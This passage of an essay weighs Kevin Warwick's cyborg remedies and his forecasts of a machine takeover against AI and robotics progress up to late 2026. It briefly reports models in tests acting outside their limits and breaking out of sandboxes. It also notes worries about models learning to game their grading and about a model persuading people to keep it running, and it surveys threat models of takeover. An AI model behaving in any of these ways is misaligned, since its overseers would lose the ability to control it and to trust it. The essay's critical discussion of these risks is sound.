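Warwick and the computers exchanged only very simple signals. The computers received signals that he was moving his hand, and he received pulses whose number or rate conveyed one thing at a time. No memory, calculation or judgement passed from a computer into his mind. He had asked *Wired* readers whether they would need to learn any mathematics if they could call up a computer by thought, but someone who gets an answer that way understands mathematics no better than someone who gets it from a calculator. *Cyborgs r us* (2004) makes a similar point, that people could equally well carry or wear the tools a cyborg might have.

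Warwick's best reply is about speed. He thought speech too slow and imprecise, and typing has much the same faults. With a fast enough link, consulting a computer might become so much like remembering that the distinction would stop mattering. This may be possible, though not with a badge or a telephone, and it would take a far richer connection than 25 electrodes in a wrist.

Even a perfect link to a machine would not make the brain think faster. In a crisis like the one Warwick imagined for his Laser Curtain, an implant could save the time a commander spends reading a screen and pressing a button, but not the time she spends thinking. If the machine does the thinking and she only approves the result, her side still has the same reason to leave her out.

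The remedy therefore works only if the human brain continues to add something the machine lacks. Bishop thinks it always will. If so, people may be able to stay in control with ordinary screens and keyboards, and implants would be helpful but not necessary. If he is wrong, it is hard to see how implants would help for long. They would be decisive only if people could contribute something essential, but not quickly enough without surgery. Warwick never showed that this was likely, as his argument required.

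Progress since 2002 has mostly been in medicine. Warwick's 2016 article describes how researchers used the same kind of array to let paralysed people move a cursor and then a robot arm, and how one man regained some control of his own arm. In later trials, researchers have turned brain signals into text for people who cannot speak. This work restores abilities lost to illness or injury, and none of it has made a healthy person more intelligent.

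Warwick's timetable slipped. He told Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* in 2008 that he hoped to have a sensor in his brain by 2015. Charles Higgins, an engineer and neurobiologist at the University of Arizona, pointed out that he might struggle to find a doctor willing to implant it without a medical reason. In an article for MIT Technology Review, written after he had moved to Coventry University, Warwick still expected implants to provide machine intelligence only "in the long term". He told Abram in June 2019, 17 years after his 2002 implant, that as far as he knew nobody had done any further experiments on enhancement.

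### Who decides, and who is left out

A link to a machine can increase a person's control. Warwick has worked with surgeons in Oxford on deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses into the brain. Their AI system learns to predict from a patient's brain activity when a tremor is about to start, so that the device can prevent it. Although the machine determines when to stimulate her brain, the patient gains control of her body. This works because she knows what she wants the device to do and can tell whether it is doing it.

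It would be much harder to tell with a machine that was more intelligent than its user and supplied part of the user's judgement. Warwick himself told Salon that a cyborg's "values and judgment will change", and he wrote in *Wired* that machines might come to matter more to cyborgs than another human life. In *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), he pointed out that cyborgs could act against humanity's interests. In 2016 he wrote that people whose nervous systems are linked to a networked computer allow their autonomy to be compromised, and he asked whether it was morally acceptable for them to become "mere nodes on an intelligent machine network".

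People's values change when they have children or move to another country, and we don't usually think they have lost control of themselves. A change in values is a loss of control only if the person can no longer examine it and reject it. If a machine has altered a person's judgement, the alteration itself may lead her to approve of it, so we can learn very little from her approval.

A cruder danger is that an implant carrying signals in both directions could let a hostile machine control a person. In *Wired*, Warwick described similar control over a cockroach, which he mentioned as a step towards his own work. Researchers at the University of Tokyo had connected the insect's motor neurons to a microprocessor and used artificial signals to make it move, whatever it might otherwise have done. Implants are safe only if the machines they connect to are loyal, so they do not solve the problem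 of making loyal machines.

Warwick expected people without implants to fare badly even if the remedy worked. The London Review of Books quotes a passage from *I, Cyborg* in which he says that not everyone has to become a cyborg, but warns that those who remain "mere humans" are likely to become a sub-species. He told Scientific American, "Just like we have cows now, so we'll have humans in the future." In 2016 he wrote that he was happy with the situation as long as he was one of the enhanced, and that those who wished to remain human "may not be so happy".

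This repeats the 2050 forecast with cyborgs in place of machines. If more intelligent beings do treat less intelligent ones as livestock, implants would save only the people who had them. If they don't, machines need not treat us that way either, and the remedy is much less urgent. Warwick had already said that cyborgs' values would change and that they would probably look down on us, which weakens the possible reply that they would keep some sympathy for the rest of us because they had once been human.

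The choice would not be very free either. An adult choosing between surgery and the status of a cow is under considerable pressure, and Warwick expected children to have implants within a few years of birth, when they would be too young to choose. Each person who accepted an implant would also put those who refused at a greater disadvantage, creating the same kind of rivalry he blamed for giving machines power. The treaty he had called for in 1997 would have been difficult to write and harder to enforce, but it was meant to protect everyone.

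## How the predictions look in December 2026

The urgency of Warwick's remedies depended on when machines would take over. People usually quote his date of 2050, but he and his publisher also gave several others, and the dates are inconsistent.

Warwick's earliest prediction, which Connor reported on 11 September 1995, is also his most cautious. He said a takeover could begin by the "end of the next century", which means about 2100. In the same talk, he said that within 50 years somebody would build a computer that matched some human thinking abilities. Machines would then become able to copy themselves, and in time they would surpass most people.

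The boldest dates come from the publisher, who promised on the back of the 1997 edition that there would be robots with the brain power of cats within five years and robots more intelligent than humans in "10 to 50 years", and added that this was not science fiction. The journalist Martin Robbins quoted the jacket in a 2014 article for Vice, *We Must End Our Obsession with Robots That Look Like Humans*.

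Three later estimates are closer to his own words. In 1999 he predicted, in Salon's paraphrase, that computer brains would be at least roughly as powerful as human brains in 20 to 30 years. In 2019 an interviewer for BBVA OpenMind, a website run by the Spanish bank BBVA, reminded him that he had said in 2013 that people might build a robot with a human-sized brain in 10 to 15 years. He was vaguer in a 2013 essay that MIT Technology Review later ran, writing that we would "shortly" see thinking robots with brains not too unlike ours.

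| Made | Prediction | Whose words | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A computer matches some human thinking abilities | Warwick, reported by Connor | 2045 | Came true early |
| 1995 | Machines could begin to take over | Warwick, reported by Connor | About 2100 | Open |
| 1997 | Robots have the brain power of cats | Publisher's jacket, quoted by Vice | 2002 | Failed |
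| 1997 | Robots are more intelligent than humans | Publisher's jacket, quoted by Vice | 2007 to 2047 | Open |
| 1997 | Machines rule and keep people in camps | Warwick, in the book's second chapter | 2050 | Open, but the chapter implies machine control of births by 2022, which did not happen |
| 1999 | Computer brains have about the power of human ones | Warwick, paraphrased by Salon | 2019 to 2029 | True of some abilities and not of others |
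| 2013 | A robot has a brain the size of a human one | Warwick, recalled by BBVA OpenMind | 2023 to 2028 | Not yet |
| 2013 | Thinking robots have brains much like ours | Warwick, in MIT Technology Review | "Shortly" | Failed |

Warwick's two predictions of 1995 were hard to get wrong. He pointed out in the same talk that chess computers could already beat some of the best players, so a machine arguably matched "some" human thinking when he spoke. He also said only that a takeover "could" begin by 2100, which would not be proved wrong if no takeover ever began.

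The publisher's prediction about cats was testable, and it was wrong. A cat can jump on to a shelf, stalk a bird and remember who feeds it, and no robot in 2002 came close to matching that.

### Warwick's revisions of 2013 and 2019

By 2013 Warwick had moved from robots with computers for brains to robots with brains grown from living cells. His essay describes how researchers grew brain cells from unborn rodents on a grid of 64 electrodes. They then looked for a pair of electrodes where a pulse at one made the cells near the other respond more than 60 per cent of the time. When the robot's sonar detected a wall, a computer sent a pulse to the first electrode, and if the cells at the second responded, the robot turned.

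The robot got better at avoiding walls with practice, because pathways in regular use tended to strengthen. But the cells sometimes failed to respond to a wall, or fired when there was none. The robot was still learning this skill eleven years after the book jacket's deadline for the cat, although the Seven Dwarfs robots had learned it in the 1990s.

Each culture had 100,000 to 150,000 neurons and gave useful responses for about three months. Warwick thought it realistic that cultures would grow to billions of neurons within a few years, and he asked whether a robot with as many human neurons as a person should have similar rights. Progress has been much slower. IBTimes UK's *Scientists Use Living Human Brain Cells To Decode Braille at 83% Accuracy* (2026) reports that researchers used human brain cells to help read Braille and explored similar systems for guiding a robot dog. This work goes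 well beyond avoiding walls, but Warwick's question about rights is not yet pressing.

In 2019, BBVA OpenMind asked Warwick whether the brain-sized robot could still arrive by 2025. He said he didn't think anybody had yet built a brain that size, "either biologically or technologically". He added that AI had advanced tremendously, especially in business, but he neither reaffirmed the date nor gave a new one. The same year, he told Abram that human-level AI was not here yet. He said machines were still poor at doing many different kinds of thing, though it remained to be seen how much that mattered.

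He had also passed up a good opportunity to claim that he had been right. In 2014 he and a research student ran a Turing test at the Royal Society in London, in which judges converse with a hidden person and a hidden program and try to tell which is which. A program posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy passed by Warwick's standard, which required 30 per cent of the judges to fail to identify it as a machine. He told Abram that it was a good test of conversation "but nothing more".

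Warwick does not seem to have given a new date for human-level machines since 2019, but he was still sure of the danger. He told BBVA OpenMind that if AI reached human level, it would "shoot ahead" within a few years and might not put up with people who made stupid decisions.

### Surpassing people

Warwick's 1999 estimate runs to 2029, and machines have already met it in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on its hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5 per cent.

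AI has also settled questions that people could not. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. When Warwick told Salon in 1999 that computers surpassed us in mathematical ability, he was talking about number crunching, but they can now also do the kind of mathematics that mathematicians do.

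Ordinary office work has turned out to be harder. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system that has to check its own work.

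The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, so the best model still fails on most of the projects. But the best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

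A machine can prove the Unique Games Conjecture and still fail at Epoch's office tasks, which would give a person capable of that proof little trouble. This supports Warwick's old claim that machine intelligence is a different kind from ours. It also means there may never be a single date when machines become "more intelligent than humans". But the prediction on the book's jacket has until 2047 to come true, and given the progress of the last year or so, it would be rash to bet against it for work done on a computer.

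### Robots with bodies

However, the subtitle of "March of the Machines" predicted that a new race of robots would rule the world. The machines that prove theorems have no bodies and run in data centres, and people see most of their output on screens.

Robots have improved since the 1990s. Rogerr, the Reading robot, was supposed to follow an infrared transmitter on Warwick's belt through a half-marathon, but it fell over a kerb at the start. In April 2025 a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra completed a half-marathon in Beijing in two hours and 40 minutes. It also followed a man with a transmitter, and its handlers had to change its batteries on the way. Since 2020 the American company Boston Dynamics has sold a four-legged robot that climbs stairs and crosses rough ground. In the 2050 scenario the machines keep human labourers partly because wheeled robots cannot do those things, so that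 reason disappeared 30 years before the scenario is set.

Hands are a harder problem than legs. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that developers were training humanoids largely on video of people at work. Video shows how fingers move but not what they feel, and people depend on touch for almost everything they do with their hands. Brooks may be too pessimistic, as many people were about software. But no robot yet looks after itself as well as a stray cat, which finds its own food, avoids traffic and raises kittens without human help.

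### A different route

Warwick expected machines to learn from their own experience, as his dwarfs did. He compared a learning robot to a small child, whose conclusions a parent cannot always predict. He told Abram that a robot would be even harder to predict because its senses differ from ours. He told Salon that intelligent robots could create their own languages.

The leading models of 2026 began with our languages instead. Their developers trained them first on huge amounts of text, pictures and computer code that people had made, and then on feedback and practice at tasks. A robot driving round an enclosure could not have gathered as much data. This reliance on what people had recorded probably explains much of the uneven progress, since people have written down a great deal of mathematics but very little about how it feels to pick up an egg.

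Training on human writing also changes the danger in two ways that Warwick did not foresee. A model starts with a great deal of information about how we argue, what we fear and how we deceive each other, which Warwick's robots would have had to work out from scratch. That information would help a model if it tried to persuade people to leave it running. The same writing also contains our moral ideas, which gives developers something to build on that Warwick's team lacked when its robots had two instincts and an ultrasonic sensor.

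### Losing control

Warwick always feared machines acting on their own. He told Imanol R.H. (2012), in *Cíborgs. Entrevista con Kevin Warwick*, that he could see only a catastrophic outcome if intelligent machines acted independently of humans. In DevStyler's *What does it mean to be the world’s first cybernetic man?*, he again named military use and financial trading as dangerous areas for AI.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a fair test of the military half of Warwick's forecast. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and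 over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether or how Claude was used in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

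If Amodei is right about the final decision, this was not the Laser Curtain, Warwick's imagined defence system that fires without any human action. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. At that rate, a person could keep the final decision and have too little time to make it well, though many officers can share the work, so the figure does not prove that nobody checked. Warwick was right that armies would accept this risk for speed.

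If AI contributed to the deaths at Minab, it did so by helping people make a terrible mistake. Nothing in these reports suggests that a machine pursued an aim of its own. By contrast, Warwick told Abram that a fighting machine that learned to tell friends from enemies might decide its owners were enemies, and that it would not need great intelligence to do so.

Most evidence that machines exceed their orders comes from tests. Developers report that models sometimes act outside their limits, though Anthropic's latest model did so much less often than an earlier one, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

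### Whether to make such forecasts at all

In 2000 the Royal Institution in London chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures, a well-known annual series for young people. The committee of Britain's largest AI society, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, publicly objected to the choice on 21 December. Colton, writing for the committee, said Warwick's opinions were "in many respects far removed from the majority view in AI" and that the lectures would give him a dangerous influence on how the public saw science. The committee wanted reasoned debate instead of "tantalising stories", but it did not want to silence him.

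The committee said it was writing before the lectures took place, and it conceded that Warwick probably would not frighten the children with talk of slavery. Rayner, a reader from Swindon who attended all the lectures with his youngest son, replied in a letter to the same newspaper that they were balanced and thought-provoking, and that academics seemed to criticise any scientist who reached a wide audience. He is a better witness to the lectures than the committee was, but his letter does not address the committee's main complaint, which was about the forecasts Warwick made elsewhere.

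The complaint that Warwick was far removed from the majority view also had a weakness. Colton wrote that the committee refrained from predicting AI's long-term future and got on with automating particular tasks, such as proving theorems. If most researchers did the same, it is hard to say what the majority view of the long term was. Researchers who had thought publicly about where automated theorem proving might lead could have offered people something better than Warwick's certainty.

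Robbins objected to the jacket's claims for a different reason. He thought extravagant promises had damaged the reputation of robots for decades, and that many rested on a mistake about computing power. People assumed computers would become more intelligent as they got faster, which he compared to expecting a car to turn into a spacecraft if you kept doubling its horsepower. He wrote that his laptop did plenty of things faster than he could, but could not write his article without him.

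A model could write it now. Robbins was still partly right, because a faster chip running the software of 2014 would not have written anything. Researchers also needed better learning methods and a vast supply of human writing. But they could not have used either without much more computing power, so the people he mocked were partly right too. His complaint about demonstrations has held up better. Audiences saw Honda's humanoid robot Asimo as a capable if clumsy child, while teams of engineers controlled many of its functions remotely.

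Warnings of takeover now come from prominent AI researchers. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the talk in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* A month earlier, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, had said that humankind was "toast" unless it got on AI's side, according to Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*. Warwick gave similar advice, but he meant that people should surgically link themselves to machines.

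Christiano's deadline falls about 20 years before Warwick's, and Christiano has a different reason for it. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Warwick had met a harmless version of this problem. Rogerr's builders had designed the robot to stay two metres behind an infrared source, and it followed the sun instead of Warwick. Warwick told Abram that the robot was trying to do what they had asked, which was not what they wanted. He learned from this, but his forecast relied much more on rivalry and self-preservation.

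Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the whole picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means such as auditing and monitoring. They also argue that businesses have good reason to avoid systems they cannot control, because these make expensive mistakes. This is almost the opposite of Warwick's view of competition. Their argument is convincing where the firm that makes the mistake soon pays for it, as when a self-driving car crashes. It is less convincing for armies, which may worry more about acting too slowly than about making mistakes.

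The subject is now respectable enough for a public lecture at Gresham College in London, where Jones (2025), in *AI Will Be Your Overlord*, found reasons for anxiety but also for hope. Researchers' opinions have changed as well. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, the last year of the period given on the book's jacket. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, and more than a third put it at 10 per cent or higher. They answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Warwick's confidence in a takeover would still have put him in a minority among them, but too many shared his worry for it to be dismissed as foreign to the field.
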